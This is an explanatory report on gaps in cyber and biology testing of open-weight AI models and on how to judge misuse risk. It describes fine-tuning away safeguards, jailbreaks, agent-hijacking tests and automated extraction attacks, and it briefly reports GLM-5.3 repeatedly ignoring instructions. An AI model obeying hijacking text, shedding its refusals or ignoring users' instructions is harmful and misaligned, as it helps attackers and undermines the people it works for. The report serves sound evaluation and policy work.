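# Missing cyber and biology tests in assessments of open-weight AI models, and how to judge misuse risk without them

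## Open-weight models and how their capabilities are measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed-weight model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and people can use it only through a service, such as a chat application or an API that takes requests from their own programs. Open-weight models are not necessarily open source. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most developers who publish weights don't release the training code and data, and some attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models.

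Government institutes, research groups and companies assess the capabilities of new open-weight models. Many of these assessments rely on general scores, such as results on software engineering, mathematics, science knowledge or reasoning tests, or an index that combines them. Many leave out cyber tests, which measure how well a model performs offensive security tasks, and biology tests, which measure knowledge or skill relevant to biological weapons rather than biology at large. These omissions matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones because developers can do little to limit misuse of an open-weight model after releasing it.

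### What publishing the weights changes

A developer can withdraw a closed-weight model after release, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, and then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people came to download more than three million times a month, and it could not have reversed that release in the same way. Hosting platforms can delete their copies of a model, which deters casual users, but copies on private machines remain.

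The developer also cannot see how people use the model when they run downloaded weights on their own hardware. The operator of an API, by contrast, can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts.

Safeguards, meaning anything that should stop a model from helping with harm, weaken too. Some sit outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, and a person who hosts the model can simply leave them out. Others are part of the model's training and travel with the weights. Further training, known as fine-tuning, can undo these: Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough. (Their framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models.)

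Not everyone can strip the safeguards from the largest models, because running and retraining them takes costly hardware and technical skill. But one capable team can do it and publish the result, and Tse and colleagues point out that people with few resources can then download the modified model. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards already exist.

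The benefits of open-weight models come from the same lack of central control. Researchers can study a model's internals, developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and users can keep sensitive data on their own premises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these benefits may outweigh the added risk of release for models too weak to be dangerous. Judging whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks therefore depends largely on finding out which tasks it can do and how well.

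### Capability, willingness, uplift and risk

Assessments often run together four things that need separate evidence.

A model's capability is what it can do when someone makes a serious effort to get its best performance. Evaluators call that effort elicitation. It includes choosing the prompts, tools and computing budget, and sometimes training the model further. Weak elicitation gives a score that understates the model's capability. Open-weight models require stronger elicitation because an attacker may retrain them. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend assessing what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, as well as the model as released.

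Willingness is whether a model does what a user asks. A refusal is no evidence about whether the model could have complied. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave 30 openly malicious cyber requests to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of them, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. Yet CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. The model's willingness also depended on how the requests were worded. It never refused on ten tasks that called for working attack code but had no overtly malicious framing.

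Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available means, such as a search engine, a textbook or an older model. It depends on the person as much as on the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the actor's expertise, money, materials, equipment and access. A model may add rungs by explaining, writing code or diagnosing failures, but it cannot supply centrifuges or a laboratory. The same model may therefore bring a well-equipped group up to the gate and leave a novice far below it.

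Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm. Tse and colleagues estimate it from four elements: the setting in which people deploy the model, who might misuse it, what the model makes possible without further safeguards, and how well society can withstand the result. On this view, releasing the same weights can be tolerable in a society with good defences but not in one without them.

Many arguments about releasing a model depend on marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what existing models, tools and information already allow. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the marginal risk may be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a series of releases can still raise the total risk substantially, even if the marginal risk of each is acceptable.

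### Kinds of cyber test

The simplest cyber tests are sets of questions that check a model's knowledge of security. They are easy to run and mark, but a model can pass them without being able to carry out an attack.

Capture-the-flag challenges, a format from security competitions, require the solver to exploit a deliberate weakness in a program or system. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind the weakness, and producing the flag proves that the solver got through. CAISI uses a set of 285 difficult challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. Marking is automatic and hard to dispute. However, each challenge is a self-contained puzzle, and the solver knows that a solution exists.

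Exploit-development benchmarks come closer to professional work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and an exploit is code that uses a software flaw to gain control of a system. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed version and the patch that repaired it, and earns credit for each stage it reaches, from reproducing a crash to running code of its choice on the target. This partial credit distinguishes between models that would all score zero under all-or-nothing scoring. Because the model is given a known flaw, the score does not measure how well it finds new ones.

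A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. In one range, The Last Ones, the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A range tests whether a model can sustain a long operation, which isolated puzzles cannot show. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, lists how this range differs from a real network: nobody defends it, the attacker faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that the attack can be completed. The attacker also starts with access to the network. The two institutes therefore treat a completed run as evidence about small, weakly defended networks.

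All of these scores depend on the test conditions. The institutes limited each attempt at The Last Ones to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and some models might have got further with a higher limit. When CAISI measured capability, it ran the closed-weight US models with their external safeguards switched off, but did not remove the refusals trained into every model. A model that refuses a task is scored as if it had failed, so refusals can slightly lower its capability score.

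### Kinds of biology test

Biology tests, like cyber tests, include sets of knowledge questions. Only sets that cover material relevant to weapons count as biology tests here. General science benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, measure general science ability.

In troubleshooting tests, evaluators describe laboratory work that has gone wrong and ask the model to diagnose the problem. They then compare its answers with those of human experts. These tests are meant to measure practical knowledge that people usually learn in the lab and seldom write down. A good result shows that the model can give expert-level advice, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could act on that advice.

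Trials with human novices are the only kind of biology test described here that measures uplift. Some participants work with a model and others with the internet alone, and researchers compare what the two groups achieve. The result depends heavily on which outcome the researchers choose to count. CSIS reports one study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. It also reports a trial of 153 people doing actual laboratory work, in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to completing a multi-stage task.

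CAISI also runs a safeguard test that is easily mistaken for a capability test. It asks models a private set of sensitive biological questions and grades the replies for compliance and detail, but not for accuracy. A model that answered every question at length and got every one wrong would do as badly as one that answered them all correctly. Although the results table has "biology" in its heading, the test measures the model's willingness to answer.

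### How many benchmarks become one index

AI models are rarely tested on the same set of benchmarks, and benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once the models can solve nearly every task. Several organisations therefore compare models using item response theory, a method from the design of school and psychological exams. In its evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) explains the method by comparing AI models to students and benchmark tasks to exam questions.

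Each model has an unknown capability, θ, and each task an unknown difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the gap between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The chance approaches 100% as capability rises further above difficulty, and zero as it falls further below. The analyst uses a computer to find the values of θ and δ that best reproduce a table of results. A model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high θ, and a task that only strong models solve gets a high δ.

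The table of scores can have many gaps, as long as the tests that different models took overlap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations, to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Only differences on such a scale are meaningful. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.

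CAISI's scale is easiest to read in terms of odds: the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the formula above the odds equal e^(θ − δ), so when two models face the same task its difficulty cancels out and only the gap between the models remains. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds by 10, which gives

odds ratio = 10^(difference / 400)

Take a gain of 200 points. The odds ratio is 10^(200/400), the square root of 10, or about 3.2. Suppose the weaker model has a 20% chance on some task. Its odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 3.2 gives about 0.79, and 0.79/(1 + 0.79) is a chance of about 44%. The same 200 points do very different things to other starting chances:

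| Chance before | Odds before | Odds after a 200-point gain | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.79 | 44% |
| 50% | 1 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 90% | 9 | 28 | 97% |

The formula for CAISI's scale does not apply to every index. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index of the research group Epoch AI, give each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, so a given gap in capability changes the odds more on some benchmarks than on others.

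An index also lets evaluators express the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models as a lag, the time between a closed-weight model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The lag depends on which tests are used. In spring 2026, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models, while the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report implied a lag of about two months.

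All of this assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not literally true but keep the assumption for simplicity. In their results, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. A single benchmark can also measure more than one ability. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) found this in WildJailbreak, which combines harmful prompts with harmless ones that check for needless refusals. Results on the harmful prompts tracked safety more closely, while results on the harmless ones tracked general reasoning.

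For these reasons, some organisations, including CAISI and Epoch AI, fit a separate index to cyber tasks alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is based on Epoch AI's cyber index. A narrower index uses less data. When UK AISI and CAISI had to estimate Kimi K3's cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, the margin of error was wider than for the other models.

CAISI's overall index for DeepSeek V4 Pro gave equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Cyber tasks therefore made up a fifth of the index, and a strong mathematics score could offset a weak cyber score. The index did not directly measure biological weapons capability.

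## Finding out which tests were run

Assessments of the same model can include different tests. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains cyber results, while Z.ai's release material for that model contained none. A claim that tests are missing should therefore name the assessor, the model and the date, and be based on the document in which the assessor published its results.

### How to take the inventory

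The first step is to identify the exact version of the model, because developers release several models under nearly the same name, and results for one may not hold for the next. According to Z.ai's model card, the page that accompanies the weights, *GLM-5.3* (2026) has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai changed only the post-training, the later stages of training that build on a base model. The score on ExploitBench, the exploit-development benchmark, still rose from 24.4 to 54.4, so GLM-5.2's cyber results would have been a poor guide to GLM-5.3's abilities.

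The tested version can also differ from the released one. CAISI ran a compressed form of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that form to its own users. To check that compression had not weakened the model much, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

The next step is to collect all the documents that came with the release and read beyond their summaries, which can leave out tests. Reflection, an AI company, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The abstract of the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for how often Beam refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, but it mentions no cyber or biology tests. The report's roughly 40-page safety chapter includes both kinds of test. Methods sections and appendices can also contain details that summaries omit. For example, an appendix to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 explains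 which safeguards were active during each test.

For each test, write down what earns a point, because the heading does not always show whether the test measures capability or willingness.

It also helps to record who ran each test and under what conditions. Z.ai ran most of the tests behind the GLM-5.3 scores on its card, but two other organisations, Proximal and Artificial Analysis, ran one benchmark each. According to the footnotes, Z.ai gave each model two or six hours per task on ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploitation tasks, and adjusted for how fast each model usually generates text. That speed was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In two hours of continuous output, GLM-5.3 could write about 830,000 tokens and Kimi K3 about 290,000, so Kimi K3's lower score partly reflects its speed.

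It also helps to distinguish a test that was not run from one with no published result. Sometimes the tester states that it did not run a test, but more often the document contains no result, which leaves open whether anyone ran the test privately. For example, UK AISI tested the cyber capability of open-weight models internally during 2025, but did not publish an analysis of how far they trail closed-weight models until July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Before then, an outsider would have been wrong to conclude from the lack of a published comparison that UK AISI had made none.

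### What nine assessments covered

The table below applies these rules to four developers' releases and five government assessments. "Yes" means the assessor reported at least one result of that kind, and "no" means it reported none. A question mark means the available evidence is inconclusive. "Remark" means the assessor commented on refusals during capability tests but did not measure them separately.

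| Assessment | Software engineering | Reasoning and science | Cyber capability | Biological capability | Refusals | Safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on DeepSeek V4 (spring 2026) | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Z.ai on GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No | ? |
| Z.ai on GLM-5.3, model card (August 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reflection on Beam (November 2026) | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
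| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 (July 2026) | No | No | Yes | No | Remark | No |
| UK AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (July 2026) | No | No | Yes | No | Remark | No |

All five assessments by government institutes include cyber tests. CAISI used two cyber benchmarks, CVE-Bench and Cybench, when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench and one cyber range, but published no software engineering, science or mathematics scores. A separate UK AISI study that month also covered only cyber, using several cyber ranges and 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from work for technical people with little security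 knowledge to work for specialists with over ten years' experience. AISI warned that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from the results.

Developers do not consistently publish cyber results. Z.ai published none with GLM-5.2 but did with GLM-5.3, and Reflection published them for Beam. DeepSeek's row is mostly question marks because CAISI's description of the company's technical report gives enough information to fill in only one cell. CAISI reproduced a score that DeepSeek had published on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, so DeepSeek did report science results. CAISI also names a cyber benchmark that DeepSeek did not use, CTF-Archive-Diamond, but CAISI created that benchmark itself, and DeepSeek may still have reported other cyber results.

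Biology tests are missing much more often than cyber tests. Seven of the nine assessments report cyber capability, but only Reflection's certainly reports biological capability. All five government assessments test cyber, and none reports biological capability. Nine assessments are too few to give a rate for the whole field, but they show that assessors interested in misuse do not always test biology.

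Reflection's report also gives an example of fuller biology testing. The company gave Beam 503 questions in four sets, which covered routine molecular biology, advanced research problems, practical virology, and laboratory work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons. In two further tests, Beam worked as an agent, using software tools over many steps. In one, it divided DNA sequences into fragments that a laboratory could order and reassemble. In the other, it tried to disguise sequences from the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education planned on paper, for five hours, how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Half of them used Beam and half used Kimi K3.

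The last column has no "yes" entries. CAISI states that it did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with the trained-in refusals removed, although attackers can make such versions.

### Z.ai's change of practice

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The company presented it as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and also reported science and mathematics scores. CAISI reviewed the company's published results and found none for cyber capability, safeguards such as refusals, or agent security, which is a model's resistance to attackers who try to take it over while it works for someone else.

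Two months later the company put cyber capability at the centre of a release. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners were to test the model in the meantime. The weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German technology site. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. (Concordia AI, as Z.ai's partner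 on a risk framework, is not a disinterested observer.)

Z.ai gives its reason on the model card, under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability". It writes that as it scaled up post-training, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". The *GLM-5.3* card, from August, has results from three cyber benchmarks. CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks, measures what Z.ai calls vulnerability discovery, and ExploitGym and ExploitBench measure exploitation. The card also lists GLM-5.2's scores on all three, although the June release included no cyber results for that model.

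The card has no biology test, no measurement of refusals and no result for a version of the model with its safeguards removed. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* reports that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Screening and monitoring depend on whoever hosts the model, and the card does not show how well any of these protections works.

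The announcement seems to have drawn further testing, again mostly of cyber capability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested the model's ability to build exploits and its safeguards in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). They did the work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed-weight models. They also mention that CAISI had published a cyber assessment on 17 September. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in October the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios and, in separate tests, found that it repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October with an evaluation of the model's exploit development, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

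### Results that somebody else published

Test results missing from a developer's release may appear in a competitor's. Z.ai's card includes cyber scores for Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a later version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking also includes scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Searching for the model's name, as well as for the developer's documents, can therefore turn up more results. The next table lists organisations that have published cyber capability results for six open-weight models.

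| Model | Who has published cyber results |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, UK AISI, Z.ai (August version) |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, UK AISI, Z.ai (two months after release) |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI jointly, Z.ai |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Z.ai |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular, Japan's AI Safety Institute |

For biology, one document reports results for all six models. When the Reflection Team tested Beam, it ran the same automated biology tests on 12 other open-weight models, including these six. The results fill a gap that CAISI left in July. In Reflection's tests four months later, GLM-5.2 had the highest score of all 13 models on practical virology.

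Reflection had a stake in these comparisons. It justified releasing Beam by arguing that the model adds little to what people can already download, and that argument is stronger when other models do well. However, it ran every model three times with the same limit on answer length. An independent repetition would be better evidence than another developer's table, but readers in late 2026 at least have these measurements, and previously there were none.

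A model can also have cyber results but no biology results. Kimi K2 Thinking has cyber results from CAISI, but Reflection ran its biology tests on two later Kimi models instead. Those biology results cannot be used for Kimi K2 Thinking, for the same reason that GLM-5.2's cyber results could not be used for GLM-5.3.

### Results that are easy to put in the wrong column

**Biology questions in a science benchmark.** CAISI's science tests include GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience, which both contain biology but should be counted as science tests. FrontierScience has one part with olympiad problems and another with open-ended problems that resemble pieces of doctoral research. CAISI used only the olympiad part for GLM-5.2, so the result is limited even as a measure of research skill.

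Among the 13 models in Reflection's results, Beam ranked eighth on both routine molecular biology and advanced research problems, but tied for third on virology and ranked first on dangerous human pathogens. The first place means little by itself, because the top five models were within one percentage point of each other. But a reader who saw only the two general biology tests would have thought Beam was average and missed that it was among the strongest models on the subjects closest to misuse.

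CAISI's biology measure for GLM-5.2 should be classed as a refusal test because it "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". It gauges detail by counting how many keywords relevant to the request appear in the reply. BioTIER, the refusal benchmark in Reflection's report, similarly counts any reply that deals with the substance of a prompt as an answer, even if it is wrong. It has 398 high-risk prompts that a model should decline and 144 harmless ones that it should answer.

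Refusals can also make a model look less knowledgeable than it is, because three of Reflection's four question sets count them as wrong answers. For the fourth, a set of advanced research problems, Reflection reports scores with and without refusals. Beam scored 37.9% overall and 39.8% with refusals left out, which suggests that refusals lowered its score only slightly on that set.

Some test results could go in two columns. Gray Swan, a security company that Reflection hired, used an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts to extract help with each of 50 biological scenarios. An attempt succeeded only if the model's reply earned at least 13 of 18 points for specific operational details. A model fails this test only if it is willing to help and can produce the details, so a good result could come from firm refusals or from ignorance. Since Gray Swan set out to measure willingness,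 the result fits best under refusals, with a note that ignorance could also explain it.

**Other tests of safety and security.** CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking includes a censorship test, which measures how often the model's answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. It doesn't measure whether the model refuses to help an attacker. Agent hijacking tests, which CAISI ran on GLM-5.2 and Reflection ran on Beam, are also easy to mistake for misuse tests. In these, someone hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for a user. The model is the target, so the score doesn't show how well it could attack anything else.

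**Cyber results inside an average.** CAISI's eight-month lag figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro combines domain scores that vary widely. The model did better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but solved only 32% of the cyber challenges, compared with 46% for Opus. The 32% is an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used its statistical model to fill in the rest. The inventory should list this as a partial cyber test.

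A claim about coding can also cover cyber tasks. CAISI commented that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for "coding", which it defined to include both software engineering and cyber tasks. Z.ai had made a similar claim for the model, but based it on "standard coding benchmarks", with no cyber results.

Indices from outside organisations call for the same check, but the reader has to find out which of the benchmarks the model took as well as which ones the index includes. The table of scores has gaps, so two models can appear side by side in an index after taking different tests. This can happen in Epoch AI's separate cyber index too, although that index avoids the problem of averaging across domains.

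CAISI and UK AISI switched off only the external safeguards of closed-weight US models. Reflection tested whether Beam would stop refusing when given hostile instructions by an application's developer, such as an order to ignore its safety training. Neither procedure shows what a model can do after someone has changed its weights to stop it refusing, so neither counts as a "yes" in the last column.

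**Risk ratings.** Reflection rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for both biological weapons and cyber offence. The rating is a judgement based on test results, obstacles to misuse outside the model and what other models already make available. It means Beam does not materially worsen the threat compared with similar open-weight models. A later model could do better than Beam on every test and keep the same rating if its competitors had improved as much.

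## Why cyber and biology tests are left out

Assessors seldom explain why a document contains no cyber or biology results. A few give reasons on their methods pages, and researchers and journalists report others. The rest are inferences from how assessors behave. A reason that justifies keeping test questions secret may not justify skipping the test.

### Untested, unpublished or summarised

METR, a research nonprofit that measures how long a software task AI agents can complete, makes it fairly easy to tell what it has not tested. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it publishes an estimate as soon as a model is public and METR has a figure it can stand behind, so a gap in the results means that METR has no such figure. The page also lists recent models that have no estimate.

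Missing results are harder to interpret for companies, because many of them test without publishing. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper that introduced the refusal benchmark Reflection used, reports that most frontier firms now run proprietary biosecurity evaluations. DeepSeek may also have run unpublished tests. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, cite a September 2025 *South China Morning Post* story in which unnamed sources described an internal evaluation of frontier risks. The sources did not give the evaluation's scope or date, so the story is not evidence that DeepSeek tested biology in particular.

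Meta disclosed slightly more about its Llama models. It said it had evaluated them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no account of the methods or results. Without those details, readers can note that a test took place but cannot use it to judge misuse risk.

Meta later published much more about another model while still keeping its most sensitive tasks private. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers tests of biological knowledge and experimental design, including private evaluations of work directly relevant to harmful agents or deliberate stand-ins for them. Meta found that the model did no better than three similar open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick, and said this made the release acceptable. Outsiders cannot repeat the private tests,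 but they can see Meta's reason for the decision and challenge it.

### The assessment has another purpose

METR says it has limited capacity and gives priority to evaluations that help it assess risks from autonomous AI. A model's knowledge of virology has little bearing on that assessment.

Cyber is different because METR's tasks already include it, alongside software engineering and machine learning. METR combines results from all these tasks into a "time horizon". It measures how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR has measured time horizons for open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. These partly reflect cyber skill, but a single figure does not show how much.

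Government assessors also follow instructions about what to evaluate. NIST, which houses CAISI, said a 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models was a response to the US government's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. That instruction doesn't cover open-weight models from other countries, although CAISI included OpenAI's gpt-oss for comparison.

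Developers' reasons for leaving out these tests have to be inferred from how they present their models. Z.ai emphasized coding scores when it launched GLM-5.2, and Reflection designed Beam for coding, reasoning and agentic work. Someone choosing a coding assistant doesn't need a score on dangerous pathogens, and a developer could fairly argue that a product page should cover what customers want to know.

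That reply works for a buyer's guide and for METR, provided neither draws conclusions about misuse. It is weaker for a developer, because a developer also decides whether to publish weights it can never recall, and that decision affects people who will never buy the product. Reflection was selling to much the same customers as Z.ai and still reported both cyber and biology tests.

### Tests are expensive and experts are scarce

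The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development, the most ambitious biology tests, are rare and expensive, and that law and ethics limit what researchers may do. For example, researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon.

Ordinary capability tests take effort too. METR runs a model six times on each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. This should take a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because systems break down and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. For open-weight models, METR also has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, since METR's tasks are private.

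The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) suggests that a thorough evaluation needs at least 20 working days for most risks and methods. It also asks for evaluators with relevant expertise, typically shown by a doctorate or three years' work in the field. Even governments are short of such people. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's own evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin.

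A small developer could argue that a poor test is worse than none. If its staff don't know how to get the model to show its full abilities, they will publish a low score that falsely reassures people.

But some tests cost far more than others. Putting Reflection's 503 biology questions to 13 models three times produces about 19,600 answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the company generated over 100 million attempts, about 5,000 times as many, during the main stage of Beam's reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Any company that can afford to train a frontier model can therefore also run question sets on it.

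Experts have to write the test questions, but the same questions can be reused for many models. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public benchmark, has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Dombrowski and colleagues include it in a free toolkit for testing open-weight models. Cost is a fair reason for leaving out laboratory trials and large studies with novices, but not for leaving out every biology test. Nor does it explain why a developer withholds results it already has.

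### Publication could help attackers

An information hazard is information that could enable harm simply by becoming known. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, the most direct biology or cyber test would give a model realistic dangerous requests and compare its replies with correct answers written by experts. They knew of no such benchmark and warned that publishing one could pose serious security risks, because the answer key would itself be a set of instructions.

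The researchers worked around the problem in two ways. They tested models' knowledge with the WMDP benchmark, whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover subjects close to dangerous ones. To test models' willingness to help with misuse, they wrote 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and released them without answers.

A publication about a test is less hazardous the less it reveals of the questions and answers. An answer key or a model's correct replies could help an attacker directly. A percentage score contains no method, but it might help someone choose which model to download, which is the best argument for withholding scores on open-weight models in particular. However, an attacker can download several models and try them, and the people who most need the scores are those deciding whether to release, host or defend against a model. Disclosing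 only that a test took place gives an attacker almost no help.

Evaluators can keep their test questions secret and still disclose a good deal. CAISI publishes the results of its biology refusal test but keeps the questions private, and Meta did the same with its capability tests for Code World Model. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice send regulators their full results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. They also give the public a summary, from which they may remove sensitive details.

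Researchers can also delay publishing their results. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) followed coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security in which researchers tell a developer about a weakness before they tell the public. This gives the developer of a closed-weight model time to fix its service, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. The most useful time to test an open-weight model and warn its developer is therefore before release.

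Information hazard is also a weaker reason to withhold cyber tests than biology tests. ExploitBench uses software flaws that already have patches, so publishing its tasks gives attackers little help against updated systems, whereas human biological vulnerabilities can't be patched in the same way. This may partly explain why public cyber results are more common, although that is an inference. Cyber tests that uncover new flaws still need to stay secret until someone fixes the flaws.

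### Closed-weight models refuse the tasks

Assessments usually compare models, and refusals can make the comparison unreliable. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model consistently refused, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026). Similar experiences may lead other assessors to drop cyber or biology tests, though this is an inference. Their concern would be reasonable, since a chart on which the strongest closed-weight models score close to zero because of refusals would badly mislead anyone who took it as a measure of ability.

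However, the refusals affect the closed-weight model's score, and the assessor can still test the open-weight model, which refused none of the tasks in SaferAI's case. Some useful comparisons do not need a closed-weight model. Reflection and Meta compared their models with other open-weight ones, which is the comparison that matters most for marginal risk. Troubleshooting tests can compare a model with human experts.

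Where a comparison with closed-weight models does matter, CAISI avoids part of the problem by testing US models with their external safeguards off. Private assessors can't do this without the developer's help. Some would get that help under the EU's code of practice, whose signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards. However, each company sets its own criteria for choosing the evaluators. An assessor without such access can leave the closed-weight model's cell blank, explain why, and still publish the open-weight model's result.

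### The tests may not measure what matters

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt biology tests. A model may have seen similar questions in its training data, which would inflate its score. Developers can also train a model to do well on a benchmark without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Success on written or simulated tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, says safety benchmarks for the most serious risks are still in development.

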